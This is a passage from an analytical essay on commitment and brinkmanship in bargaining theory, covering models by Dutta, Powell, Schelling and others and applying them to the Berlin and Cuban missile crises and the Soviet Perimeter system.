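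If each demands 0.9 instead, conceding brings only 0.1 and costs 0.8k, so a player will concede only if k is below 0.125. A player with k = 1 could have backed down from the first pair of demands but will hold firm after the second. The more A asks for, the less B gets by conceding and the further B has to retreat from its own demand.

Dutta sets the value of an impasse at 0. The last column of this table adds a disaster loss of L = 2 to the same calculation.

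| Both demand | Left for the player who concedes | Amount conceded | Concedes if k is below (L = 0) | Concedes if k is below (L = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 2.6 |

A revoking cost large enough to hold a negotiator to his position in a wage dispute may therefore be too small to hold a government to its own when the alternative is war. But in the last column, an extreme demand still makes retreat harder.

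This gives a player a reason to moderate its own demand. Suppose k = 1 for both players and there is no disaster loss. If A demands 0.9, B can do better than accept the remaining 0.1 by demanding 0.5. The demands then exceed the surplus by 0.4. B would get 0.1 by conceding but lose 0.4 for withdrawing its commitment, so B will certainly stick. A's high demand has made B's commitment credible by leaving B so little to gain from conceding. A would get 0.5 by conceding and lose 0.4, which is slightly better than nothing, so A gives way.

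Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, identifies which divisions survive this kind of response in a single round. Each player gets between one third and two thirds of the surplus when k = 1 for both players, and between about 47% and 53% when k = 9 for both. If A's cost per unit is three times B's and both costs are very high, A gets close to three quarters. In every equilibrium where the players don't randomise, their demands add up exactly to the surplus, so nobody pays a revoking cost and there is no impasse.

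Very high revoking costs thus lead to a precise prediction, but complete irrevocability does not. When bargaining can continue for many rounds and neither player can concede once the demands are made, any division of the surplus can be an equilibrium. So can a permanent deadlock in which both players demand everything in every round. Even a small possibility of retreat matters because each player can then make a demand that the other would rather accept at a cost than reject. This reasoning depends on both players knowing k, which the players in Crawford's model did not know.

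### When a collision becomes a delay

A commitment may also weaken with time, for example if new evidence undermines the reasons for a demand or voters lose interest in it. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) extend their earlier work to negotiations with no fixed end, in which commitments decay at random times. A side whose commitment has decayed can make a new one. The two sides start by committing to incompatible offers, then wait, and reach agreement once one side's commitment decays.

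When commitments can lapse, the loss from a collision depends on how long it takes for one of them to do so. If each of two commitments has an independent 10% chance of lapsing each month, the chance that at least one lapses in a given month is 19%, and the average wait is a little over five months. If each month of waiting uses up 1% of the remaining surplus, the average loss is about 5%. With a 1% chance of lapsing, the average wait is about 50 months and the loss is about a third. (These figures are illustrative and don't come from the paper.) More durable commitments therefore increase the loss from a collision, even though neither side is bound forever.

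Ellingsen and Miettinen find that faster decay also leads to more equal terms. On average, the player who is more patient, more firmly committed or less risk-averse gets more of the surplus. As in their earlier model, the strength of a commitment does not depend on how much a player demands.

In Dutta's 2023 paper, delay has a different source. A player is penalized for conceding during a round, but if the round ends without agreement, the player can start the next one with a lower demand and no penalty. Dutta argues that audiences notice an open concession more readily than a quiet change of position. From 1985 to 1988, the United States and Canada negotiated over the waters of the Canadian Arctic archipelago. Canada's public claim to sovereignty left its negotiators little room to compromise in an early round. In a later round they avoided the question of sovereignty, which was in effect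 a retreat.

In this model, negotiators who know each other well should agree at once, since both would see that they were heading for a worse outcome than they could have. Strangers may instead follow a ritual of opening with extreme demands and settling later. Neither side gains by giving way early, because the other's extreme demand leaves it nothing worth accepting.

This deadlock can last only so long. If the remaining wait is too long, one side can make a modest demand that the other would rather accept, even after bearing the cost of revoking its commitment, than keep waiting. Steeper revoking costs make accepting less attractive and so allow a longer deadlock. Suppose that each round of delay reduces the value of the surplus by 10% and that players ignore the details of earlier rounds. Dutta's formula then allows at most three rounds of deadlock before agreement when k = 1 on both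 sides, and at most 16 when k = 9. After 16 rounds, the surplus has lost more than four fifths of its value.

A collision can turn into a delay only if the damage builds up slowly enough for a commitment to lapse or a new round of bargaining to begin. Damage usually builds that slowly in a strike or a trade dispute, but not when two cars are heading for each other. Deliberate waiting periods are one way to add the time needed.

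### Why unanimity invites collisions

With more parties, there are more commitments that can hinder agreement. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, study groups of three or more players who divide a surplus under different voting rules. At the start of each round, every player can try to commit to rejecting any offer below a chosen amount. Each attempt binds with probability q for that round. A randomly chosen player is then released from any commitment and proposes a division. If too few players vote for the proposal, a new round begins.

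With three players, q = 0.8 and a surplus that loses 10% of its value with each round of delay, there is an equilibrium under unanimity in which each player tries to commit to about 0.49. A player expects about 0.25 from waiting for another round. If only one of the two responders is bound, the proposer can give that player 0.49, give the other 0.25 and keep 0.25. If both are bound, they want 0.98 between them, so the proposer prefers to wait. Both are bound in 64% of rounds, and the group loses an average of 15% of the surplus to delay.

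A responder would not gain by asking for less. To make agreement possible when both responders are bound, it would have to lower its demand to 0.25, which it expects to get anyway by waiting. Miettinen and Vanberg show that an equilibrium of this kind exists under unanimity for any group size and any value of q.

There may also be a better equilibrium. In the same example, each player could commit to 0.35, which leaves 0.30 for the proposer even if both responders are bound. A responder who raised its demand to 0.40 would gain 0.05 if the other's commitment failed, but would lose 0.05 if it held, because the proposer would then wait. Raising the demand therefore pays if q is below one half, so the lower demands are stable only when commitments are fairly reliable.

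Moderation is harder to sustain in larger groups, because at least one commitment is more likely to fail and leave something extra to claim. With q = 0.9, an equilibrium without delay exists for at most eight players. For a body of 27 members, such as the Council of the European Union, such an equilibrium requires q to be at least 0.97. When q is 0.4, the only equilibrium in which all players behave alike is the most aggressive one. In that equilibrium, three players reach agreement in 84% of rounds, and ten players in 7%.

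Majority voting removes the problem in this model. If two votes out of three are enough, the proposer needs only one partner and chooses the one who demands less. A player who has committed to 0.49 gets left out, so each responder gains by asking for slightly less than the other. This continues until neither demands more than it would expect to get by waiting. Agreement is immediate, and each player expects a third of the surplus. The same result holds for every rule short of unanimity, even one that requires the consent of all but one member.

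Miettinen and Vanberg connect the model to organisations that need everyone's consent. The World Trade Organization missed a deadline in December 2002 because a single member prevented consensus. In 2022, ahead of Finland's and Sweden's bids to join NATO, the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, made a public announcement that some experts interpreted as an attempt to win concessions from other members.

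The result does not make a complete case for majority voting, because the model covers only how quickly a group can divide something and leaves out the harm that a majority may do to those it outvotes. Organisations often require unanimity to protect members from that harm. Majority voting also relies on the proposer being able to seek agreement from someone else. Two drivers on one road, or two states claiming the same territory, have no such third party.

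### When today's split is tomorrow's starting point

Two parties who deal with each other repeatedly have another reason to moderate their demands. Pei studies a game in which two players divide a new surplus in every period. Each can stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to a share. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division they reached, so a concession today sets a precedent. If they commit to incompatible shares, they lose that period's surplus but can try again in the next.

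Without precedents, players would either demand everything or stay flexible, as in the one-period game. Pei shows that precedents give each player a strong reason to protect an equal share, even though they may also let a player who takes the whole surplus once keep it for good.

The argument starts from an equal division. If B were certain to commit to half, A could get half without bearing the cost of committing. But if A always stayed flexible, B would demand everything, and A would lose its share in all later periods too. In Pei's equilibrium, each player almost always commits to half. Each occasionally demands everything, just often enough to make the other willing to bear the cost of committing. Each also occasionally stays flexible, which makes it worthwhile for the other to sometimes demand everything.

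Suppose that a commitment costs 1% of the surplus, that players value next period's surplus 1% less than this period's, and that each unit of surplus is worth the same to them. Pei's equations then imply that each player commits to half in 99% of periods, stays flexible in about 1%, and demands everything in about 0.02%. The players make incompatible commitments in roughly 0.04% of periods. The chance that one player takes everything from a flexible opponent is about 1 in 250,000 per period.

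In the one-period game with perfectly reliable commitments, no disaster loss and the same 1% cost, the equilibrium in which both players randomise produced collisions 96% of the time. Players in Pei's game commit just as readily, but nearly all of their commitments are compatible. As players become more patient and the cost of commitment falls, the probability that each commits to demanding half approaches one.

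Pei proves that such equilibria exist but not that players will reach them. There are also equilibria in which, once one player holds the whole surplus, both demand everything so often that neither gets much from then on. Players could sustain an equal division by threatening each other with this outcome, but they might also end up in it. Pei therefore looks for equilibria that waste very little after any history of play, reasoning that players who see large gains from renegotiating would take them.

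The argument also depends on both sides surviving their collisions. In Pei's game, a conflict destroys one period's surplus and leaves the previous division in place, so a player who defends its half against an excessive demand loses little. Defending an equal share would be far more dangerous if a single collision could end the relationship or do lasting damage.

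## Brinkmanship: raising a shared risk step by step

Two states with large nuclear arsenals cannot count on surviving a collision and bargaining again. By the early 1960s, strategists expected that the United States and the Soviet Union would each soon be able to devastate the other even after absorbing a massive first strike. Powell (2003) explains the resulting puzzle in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*. Either state could do the other more harm in a war than the other could possibly gain, so either should have been able to force the other to back down. But carrying out the threat would also destroy the state that made it. An opponent who understood this had no reason to believe the threat, so neither state seemed able to use its arsenal to coerce the other.

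Schelling avoided the problem by making the threat smaller. Suppose two people are in a rowing boat, and one threatens to capsize it and drown them both unless the other rows. The other will not believe him, because he would never choose to drown. But he may accept a small chance of drowning to get his way, so if he starts rocking the boat enough that it might tip over, the other has a good reason to row.

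In a "threat that leaves something to chance", the player who makes the threat gives up the final decision on whether to carry it out. A government that says it may or may not retaliate seems to be bluffing, because the enemy can guess that it would rather not. Its threat is more credible if its troops are so entangled in a dispute that the government itself is unsure whether it could avoid a fight. Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper further down. Two people stand on it roped together, and neither knows exactly where they will start to slip. If the brink were a cliff edge instead, each could walk right up to it safely, so doing so would not frighten the other.

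### Where the chance comes from

Schelling's ideal device is a box containing a roulette wheel that its owner can start but not stop. The owner starts it and shows the enemy that the wheel will spin once a day, each time with a known chance of starting a total war, until the enemy complies.

Even without such a box, real governments' decisions in a crisis are partly unpredictable. A government may act on a false alarm or misread the other side's commitments. Its decision may depend on who is in the room, which studies are finished, or how an officer uses delegated authority. Allies and local commanders may do things nobody in the capital ordered. Schelling also lists a collision of commitments among these dangers.

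He therefore saw limited war as a way to create risk as well as to take ground. He pictured Western forces in Europe as a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the daily probability of general war rising as the enemy crossed one after another. To raise the risk, a government has to do something that makes the war harder to control, such as introducing new weapons or widening the area of fighting. It cannot do so by announcing that it was 2% ready for war yesterday and is 7% ready today.

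The threat behind brinkmanship is empty if governments never lose control of events. According to a policy roundtable in the international security forum RJISSF, the strategy rests on the assumption that inadvertent war is a strong possibility. Powell notes that Schelling's work was mainly theoretical and offered no systematic evidence that events could get out of control in this way. Later studies of accidents and of the command of nuclear forces have supplied much of that evidence.

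### The largest risk worth running

Suppose that winning a dispute is worth 1, conceding is worth 0 and disaster is worth −L. A player can win by accepting a single risk r of disaster. Its expected payoff is (1 − r) − rL, which is better than conceding if

r < 1/(1 + L).

This limit is the player's critical risk. It is one third if L = 2, 10% if L = 9 and 1% if L = 99. In the game of irrevocable commitment with L = 9, the break-even risk was only 5.3%, because a player who stayed flexible could still hope for half the surplus, whereas here a player can avoid the risk only by conceding.

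Powell defines a state's "resolve" as the largest risk it would run to prevail. Resolve rises with the value of winning and the harm from giving in, and falls as disaster becomes worse. It therefore depends on the state's situation and need not reflect courage or recklessness. If missile defences cut a state's loss in a disaster from 9 to 4, its resolve doubles to 20%. Powell argues that unless such defences were extremely effective, they would probably increase the risk of a nuclear weapon striking the United States, because the government would press its interests harder in a crisis. This would happen even if it judged the quality of the defences correctly.

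The same formula gives the smallest threat that works. If the target's disaster loss is 9, it will give way rather than face a risk of more than 10%, so threatening a risk just above 10% is enough. Schelling pointed out that a threat hurts the side making it when it fails, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds. An excessive threat can therefore do needless harm, since even a large threat can fail if the target never received the message or had already bound itself.

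Suppose the chance of such a failure is one in five, whatever the size of the threat, and L = 9 for both sides. The threatener would get 0 by making no threat.

- If it threatens certain disaster, it wins 1 four times in five and loses 9 otherwise, an average of −1.
- If it threatens a risk just above 10%, it wins as often but suffers disaster in only a tenth of the failures, an average of about 0.62.

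This calculation assumes that the threatener knows the target's critical risk. If the threatener does not know it, a larger threat will deter more of the opponents it might be facing but will also lower its chance of surviving if deterrence fails, so the best choice is a compromise between the two.

### How small steps accumulate

In most crises, each side can add a little risk and wait to see whether the other gives way, rather than settle everything in a single gamble. If each step carries a 2% chance of disaster, the chance of surviving ten steps is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the total risk is about 18%.

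A player with L = 9 would refuse a single gamble of 18%, because its critical risk is 10%, but it may still take all ten steps. The total risk stays below 10% for the first five steps and exceeds it at the sixth. Suppose the player is considering one more step and will concede afterwards if the other side has not. The step is worth taking if the chance that the other side will then give way is above about 18%. The risks the player has already survived don't affect this calculation, so if its estimate of that chance stays the same, the tenth step is as attractive as the first.

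States can use brinkmanship without a taste for danger, since they may be very reluctant to raise the risk but even more reluctant to back down. Powell therefore argues that Richard Betts misunderstood the strategy when he called it "risk-maximizing" in a study of nuclear crises.

The following simple calculation, which is not taken from Powell or Schelling, assumes that both sides would suffer the same loss, L, in a disaster and that both know this. As in Chicken, there are equilibria in which one side always gives way and a mixed one in which both randomise. In the mixed equilibrium, each 1% of added risk must come with about an L% chance that the other side gives way. If L = 9, the odds are 18 to 1 that one of the two players gives way before disaster strikes. The probability of disaster is then 1/(1 + 2L), or about 5.3%. Making each step smaller hardly changes this figure, because the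 players take more steps. On average, neither side does better than it would by conceding at the start.

When making an irrevocable commitment barely reduced a side's payoff, the collision rate at L = 9 was only 0.28%. But that rate covers all disputes, including those in which nobody commits, while the 5.3% applies once both sides have entered a crisis. If one side has bound itself in the earlier game, the chance that the other has too is also 1 in 19, or about 5.3%. In these simple models, the option to back down does not by itself make disaster less likely, because it also encourages each side to hold on a little longer.

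### When neither side knows the other's limit

If both states know which of them is more resolved, Powell expects no crisis, even if neither knows the other's exact limit. The less resolved state would eventually have to back down, so it does better to give way before running any risk. Crises occur when each side thinks it may well be the more resolved.

*Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell 1987) gave resolve and critical risk a firmer basis in game theory. In the model in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell 1988), two states take turns bargaining, each uncertain of the other's resolve. The state with the greatest resolve may lose in this model, contrary to the usual view that the more determined side wins. A state may even become less likely to prevail, or expect a worse outcome, as its resolve increases. The model also implies that reducing misperception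 can make a crisis less stable.

A state decides whether to hold on partly by guessing what its opponent will do, which is why the more resolved side can lose. Suppose each step adds a 2% risk, and that A has a disaster loss of 9 and B one of 19. A's critical risk is 10% and B's is 5%. A will take one more step if it sees more than about an 18% chance that B will then give way, while B needs to see about a 39% chance that A will. If A puts the chance at 15% and B puts it at 50%, A gives way and the less resolved state wins. (These figures and the ones in the next example are illustrative.)

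Misperception can also prevent a crisis. Suppose a potential challenger with L = 9 believes that the defender would give way to a 2% risk only one time in ten. A challenge is not worthwhile, so the challenger does not make one. If better intelligence then shows that the defender would give way three times in ten, a challenge becomes worthwhile, and both sides run a risk that they would have avoided if the challenger had remained mistaken. In seven cases out of ten, the defender holds firm after the first step and the challenger has to decide whether to go further. The more accurate estimate therefore causes a crisis that complete knowledge of who is more resolved would have prevented.

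Selection may explain how greater resolve could reduce a state's success. If others know that a state is usually determined, its weaker opponents avoid challenging it, and the crises it does face are against opponents ready to stand firm. The same effect could account for another result of Powell's 1988 model, that crises are less likely when the conflict of interest is severe, because each side then has reason to expect strong resistance. Powell also finds that giving a potential challenger a larger stake in the status quo may not make a challenge less likely. One possible reason is that a challenge from a state with much to lose suggests great resolve, which makes the defender more inclined to yield.

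Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, reach a conclusion that seems to conflict with Powell's. They analyse a class of crises without specifying who moves when or what each side can say. Their "contests of nerves" include the well-known models that Barry Nalebuff published in 1986 and Powell in 1989. In every such contest, a more resolved state takes greater risks and expects to do better, because it could always copy the behaviour of a less resolved state, get the same settlement at the same risk, and suffer less if war came.

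The two conclusions may be compatible. Kenkel and Schram hold the opponent's beliefs fixed and compare states that differ privately in how they would fare in a war. An opponent that learns of a change in resolve may act differently. A state may also be more resolved because giving in would hurt it more, and it can then expect a worse outcome from a crisis it might lose. Kenkel and Schram add that their pattern appears in every model with probabilistic escalation in Powell's 1990 book.

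Their exception applies when states do more than raise the risk. Sending weapons to an ally or supplying a blockaded city by air may affect the outcome directly, and some states can do these things more cheaply than others. In Kenkel and Schram's examples, a defender responds to a challenge over a territory worth 1. A cautious response carries a 5% risk of war and otherwise secures 40% of the territory. A bold response carries a 20% risk and otherwise secures 75%. The table shows the defender's expected payoff from each response.

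| | Cautious response | Bold response |
|---|---|---|
| **Contest of nerves** | | |
| Less resolved defender | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| More resolved defender | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| **Responses also have direct costs** | | |
| Less resolved defender | −0.085 | 0.04 |
| More resolved defender | 0.275 | 0.18 |

In the contest of nerves, war is worth −2 to the less resolved defender and −1 to the more resolved one, and only the more resolved defender chooses the bold response. In the second example, war is less terrible for both, and the less resolved defender also has weaker conventional forces. Carrying out the cautious response would reduce its payoff by 0.45, almost as much as the 0.5 for the bold one, so it chooses the bold one. The more resolved defender chooses the cautious response, which reduces its payoff by only 0.1. The less resolved defender therefore runs four times the risk of war that the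 other does, and observers who judge resolve by the risks a state takes would think it the more resolved of the two.

A modified brinkmanship model, whose abstract the Rising Powers Initiative reproduces, includes the choice of how much military force to use. More force brings more power but also more risk. When the balance of resolve probably favours the defender, the challenger uses less force. If risk rises more sharply with force, conflict becomes less likely at high levels of violence but more likely at lower levels.

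### Blackmail without commitment

A shared risk can also take the place of a commitment. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, consider an aggressor who demands regular payments from a weaker country and threatens war if it refuses. War would harm both sides, and neither can commit itself in advance. If all-out war is the aggressor's only weapon, it can extract nothing, because the victim knows the aggressor would never carry out the threat.

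The result changes if the aggressor can take a visible action that leads to war with some probability p. The aggressor decides when to take this action but cannot change p. In one equilibrium, the victim pays almost as much as war would cost it, and war never occurs. If the victim missed a payment, the aggressor would take the action to protect its future income. Otherwise, the victim would conclude that future refusals were also safe and stop paying for good.

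The signs in the paper's formal condition do not fit its assumption that both sides lose from war, but the argument requires that a gamble be better for the aggressor than losing the payments. With a payment of b per period and a war loss of w per period, this means

(1 − p)b > pw.

If b = 1 and w = 9, p must be below 10%. This is the critical-risk formula applied to a stream of payments instead of a single prize.

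Schwarz and Sonin illustrate the idea with the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. He demanded money and permission to stay in England. Publishing the letters would have ruined him too, so the king did not take the threat seriously. D'Eon then printed a pamphlet containing small extracts and vague hints. Each hint did a little damage and might have prompted the English to steal the rest. The king then met his demands.

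This result shows what an aggressor might achieve, but the model does not predict that the aggressor will succeed. In another equilibrium, the victim never pays and the aggressor never gambles. In others, the aggressor has to gamble regularly to remain credible. If it gambled every five years with a 1% chance of war each time, the risk of war over a century would be about 18%. Only one side can gamble in the model, so it does not cover two countries that blackmail each other.

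### From a shared risk to a doomsday machine

Unlike an irrevocable commitment, ordinary brinkmanship leaves both sides free to back down until disaster happens by chance. But Schelling observed that if the side raising the risk can also stop the danger, the opponent may wait for it to do so. He therefore preferred risks that only the opponent's withdrawal could end.

The roulette box meets this requirement. Its owner has irrevocably committed to a risk of disaster rather than to certain disaster. Committing only to a risk matters most when a threat is meant to make an opponent withdraw. A state can deter an advance by setting a trap and waiting, but to force a retreat it usually has to start the punishment before the opponent moves. Starting a certain disaster would be suicidal, whereas a small daily risk gives the opponent time to comply.

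Commitments to risk can still collide. Suppose both sides start such boxes, each with a 2% daily chance of war and each stopping only when the other side complies. If one side can still give way, doing so stops the other side's box but not its own, so the daily risk falls from about 4% to 2%. If both have also bound themselves not to give way, the boxes only delay war, which is more likely than not by the eighteenth day and almost certain in the long run.

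At the other extreme is the "doomsday machine" that Herman Kahn imagined in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), a device that would automatically destroy all human life if an enemy crossed a stated line. Kahn did not recommend building one. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the version in *Dr. Strangelove*, such a threat should be irreversible, public, frightening to the enemy, and something no sane person would carry out. Another condition in the slides is that the punishment should not be too harsh, which a doomsday machine plainly fails.

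The machine commits its owner to retaliate against an attack, because no leader can decide at the last moment to spare the world. But a sensor fault or a misread signal could set it off in peacetime, so its owner also imposes a continuing risk on everyone. If that risk were 1% a year, it would reach about 26% over thirty years. Unlike the risk in a crisis, it would continue even after the enemy complied.

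Schelling analysed this danger using a driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun. The driver accelerates and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The car may crash before the hitchhiker has time to comply, so the driver needs a speed that is frightening but survivable for a short while. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, he would have no usable threat.

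Suppose again that L = 9 for both sides, and that the chance of an accidental disaster is one twentieth of the chance that the threatener would respond to a real challenge. An automatic response certain to follow a challenge then carries a 5% risk of accident and is worth 0.5 to its owner on average. A response with a probability just above 10% deters the same opponent, carries an accident risk of about 0.5% and is worth about 0.95. In this case, making retaliation certain adds nothing to deterrence and makes an accident almost ten times as likely.

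## What the Cold War crises show

The Soviet Union eventually built something close to Kahn's doomsday machine. The system, called Perimeter and nicknamed "Dead Hand", went on duty in 1985. It was meant to ensure that Soviet missiles would still be launched in retaliation if an American attack killed everyone with the authority to give the order.

The journalist David Hoffman describes the Soviet Perimeter system in *The Dead Hand* (2009), largely from interviews with former Soviet officers and designers. In a crisis, the leadership would first have to activate the system. A small crew in a deep bunker would then check whether they had lost contact with their commanders and whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If both were true, the crew could launch rockets that would fly over the country and radio firing orders to the missiles below. Designers also considered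 a version with no crew, but by Hoffman's account the Soviet Union never built it.

Perimeter therefore took the final decision away from the national leaders but left it with a few duty officers. In *Untied Hands*, a book on how states make threats, Reiter (2025) argues that governments will not let computers decide to start wars, and concludes in the introduction that Perimeter gave no computer that power. On this evidence, the system would have depended partly on the officers' obedience. But the public evidence comes mostly from the memories of people who worked on Perimeter.

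Moscow did not announce the system, and most Americans first heard of it in 1993, when Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, described it in the New York Times. A commitment cannot make an opponent give way if the opponent doesn't know about it, which was also the flaw in the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. Perimeter may still have been useful to Moscow. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, argued that leaders who trusted the system would have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because they could wait and still be sure of retaliating.

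The crises of 1961 and 1962 tested leaders' commitments, whereas no attack ever tested Perimeter. For each crisis, historians can ask who was committed to what, whether the other side knew, and what way out remained.

### Berlin, 1961

In June 1961 Nikita Khrushchev told John F. Kennedy in Vienna that he would sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany by the end of the year, and that Western rights in Berlin would then lapse. In a broadcast on 25 July, Kennedy committed the United States to staying in West Berlin and keeping its access to the city. Each leader knew what the other had said, and the two demands could not both be met.

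Khrushchev seems to have relied on leaving the West the last clear chance to avoid war. Baliga and Sjöström repeat a story from Schelling in which Khrushchev told an American visitor that Berlin was not worth a war to the United States. When the visitor asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union, Khrushchev said no, but pointed out that the Americans were the ones who would have to cross a frontier.

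Neither side was irrevocably bound, however. Khrushchev had set the deadline himself and could move it. Kennedy had promised to defend West Berlin, but not to preserve movement between the two halves of the city. On 13 August East Germany closed the border and began to build the Wall. This made the demands that mattered most to each side compatible, because it stopped East Germans from fleeing to the West, an urgent problem for Khrushchev, without affecting anything Kennedy had promised to defend.

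The military balance also gave Khrushchev reason to be careful. According to The American Prospect (1994), American intelligence estimated later in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles in place, all at a test site and on low alert. The United States had 185, and over 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs. Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, revealed American superiority in a speech on 21 October, but Khrushchev had dropped his deadline four days earlier, so the speech cannot explain that decision.

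On 27 October American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the Wall. They stayed for about 16 hours and then backed away a few metres at a time, after private contacts between the two leaders. Sending the tanks forward raised the risk of shooting, but either government could still order them back.

Schelling saw the small American garrison in West Berlin as a tripwire. It was too weak to stop an invasion, but the deaths of its soldiers would make it very hard for Washington to stay out of the war. Reiter disputes this, and finds that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small forces to Europe to tie their own hands. Even a garrison sent for another reason, such as to reassure an ally or train local forces, could still draw a government into a war if the soldiers died. Reiter doubts this too, because he thinks opponents often won't believe that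 a few deaths would set off a war of revenge.

### Cuba: a public demand and a private concession

In September 1962 Kennedy warned publicly that the United States would not accept offensive missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union was already secretly sending them. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, later said that the president had drawn the line where he thought the Soviets would not go, and might have drawn it elsewhere if he had known what they were doing. The timing resembles Schelling's bargaining by letter, because each government took its position before it knew the other's.

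An American spy plane photographed the missile sites in October. Allison, in *At 50, the Cuban Missile Crisis as Guide*, writes that Kennedy decided at the outset that the missiles could not stay. After a week of secret discussion, Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October, demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles, and imposed a naval blockade on further arms shipments, which he called a "quarantine".

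Kennedy had now publicly committed himself to removing the missiles, and backing down would have been very damaging. But he had not said when he would act or what he would do if Khrushchev refused. The quarantine could keep new weapons out but would not remove the ones already there. Khrushchev could therefore turn his ships around without anyone shooting and without yet giving up the missiles on the island.

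Late on 27 October, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, met alone with the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin. Dobrynin (1962) reported the conversation to Moscow in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*. Soviet forces had shot down an American plane over Cuba that day, and Kennedy said the military was pressing the president to return fire in future, which would start a chain reaction that would be hard to stop. He said the United States was determined to get rid of the missile bases, if necessary by bombing them, and that he expected the Soviet Union to respond somewhere in Europe. He added that some of the generals, and others, were "itching for a fight".

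These remarks closely resemble Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, because Robert Kennedy presented the danger as events that the president might be unable to control. The cable does not show whether this was a tactic, a sincere warning or both. Dobrynin wrote that he had never seen Kennedy so upset. Kennedy asked for an answer the next day but insisted this was a request, not an ultimatum. Dobrynin replied that the Soviet government would not have accepted an ultimatum.

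The United States publicly offered to lift the quarantine and promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union stopped work on the bases and made the missiles unusable under international control. Dobrynin then asked about the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Robert Kennedy told him privately that the president was willing to remove them in four or five months but could say nothing about it publicly, because NATO had formally approved the deployment and announcing a unilateral withdrawal would tear the alliance apart.

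Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that only nine American officials knew of the deal, and that the vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, was not one of them. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told Congress that no such deal existed. When the Italian prime minister raised the possibility of one in January 1963, Kennedy and McNamara denied it. They told the allies that submarines carrying Polaris missiles were a safer and more modern replacement. According to the National Security Archive, the first authoritative American admission came at a conference in Moscow in January 1989.

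Secrecy made the concession politically tolerable for Kennedy. If a leader's penalty for revoking a commitment comes from voters or allies seeing him retreat, he can avoid much of it by retreating in secret. Khrushchev had to help keep the secret, since he could have embarrassed Kennedy by publishing the terms. In a private letter of 28 October, described in The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), he wrote that he understood how delicate the matter was for the president. Kennedy's promise to remove the Jupiters was not binding either, and Khrushchev had to withdraw his own missiles months before he could see whether Kennedy would keep it. Burr and Nuti found that Kennedy pressed his officials in December to get on with removing the Jupiters.

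For more than twenty-five years, people who studied the Cuban missile crisis without knowing about the Jupiter deal had reason to think that Khrushchev had backed down in the face of a firm American commitment, in return for little more than a promise not to invade Cuba. The deal makes the crisis weaker evidence that a player wins by binding himself.

### Cuba: what the leaders did not control

The plane Robert Kennedy mentioned was a U-2 spy plane flown by Major Rudolf Anderson, who was killed. In an account published by the National Security Archive (2008), General Leonid Garbuz, the deputy commander of Soviet forces in Cuba, recalled that he and General Stepan Grechko, who commanded the air defences, feared Anderson had photographed their missile positions. They could not find their commander, General Issa Pliyev, or reach Moscow in time. Pliyev had asked Moscow more than once for permission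 to shoot down spy planes and had received no answer. Grechko decided that he and Garbuz would take responsibility for shooting the plane down.

Moscow was slow to get a full account. In their report to Khrushchev, Malinovsky and Ivanov (1962) state that the plane entered Cuban airspace at 17:00 Moscow time and flew over the island for 81 minutes. Malinovsky (1962), the defence minister, signed the report at 10:45 the next morning, more than 16 hours after the plane came down. Khrushchev may have heard earlier by other means. But when Robert Kennedy spoke to Dobrynin, he was discussing an attack that Khrushchev had not ordered and may not have known about. American officials could easily have taken it for a deliberate escalation, but President Kennedy chose not to retaliate.

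On the same day, American warships were pursuing a Soviet submarine, B-59. The Navy used practice depth charges to signal submarines to surface. According to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010), Robert Kennedy recalled that the president covered his mouth and clenched his fist when McNamara told him about the depth charges. The Americans did not know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo.

Accounts of what happened on board differ. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, published at the time of a 2002 conference in Havana, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered an officer to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, then told him that the conditions for firing it had not been met because the hull was still intact.

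The National Security Archive (2022) gives a different account, based partly on a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade. B-59 surfaced at night because its batteries were exhausted. When Savitsky climbed onto the conning tower, searchlights blinded him and American planes were firing cannon past the boat. He thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, realised that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. Nobody passed the order on to the officer in charge of the torpedo.

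Arkhipov's own account, from 1997, is more guarded. He said only that a captain in that position could have dived without thinking and then believed he was at war. He did not directly mention the nuclear warhead or his part in the episode. The other officers who described the order had not witnessed the exchange on the tower, and the commanders' draft report of December 1962 left the incident out. The evidence that Savitsky called for the torpedo is fairly strong, since several accounts agree on it, but how close he came to firing it is much less certain.

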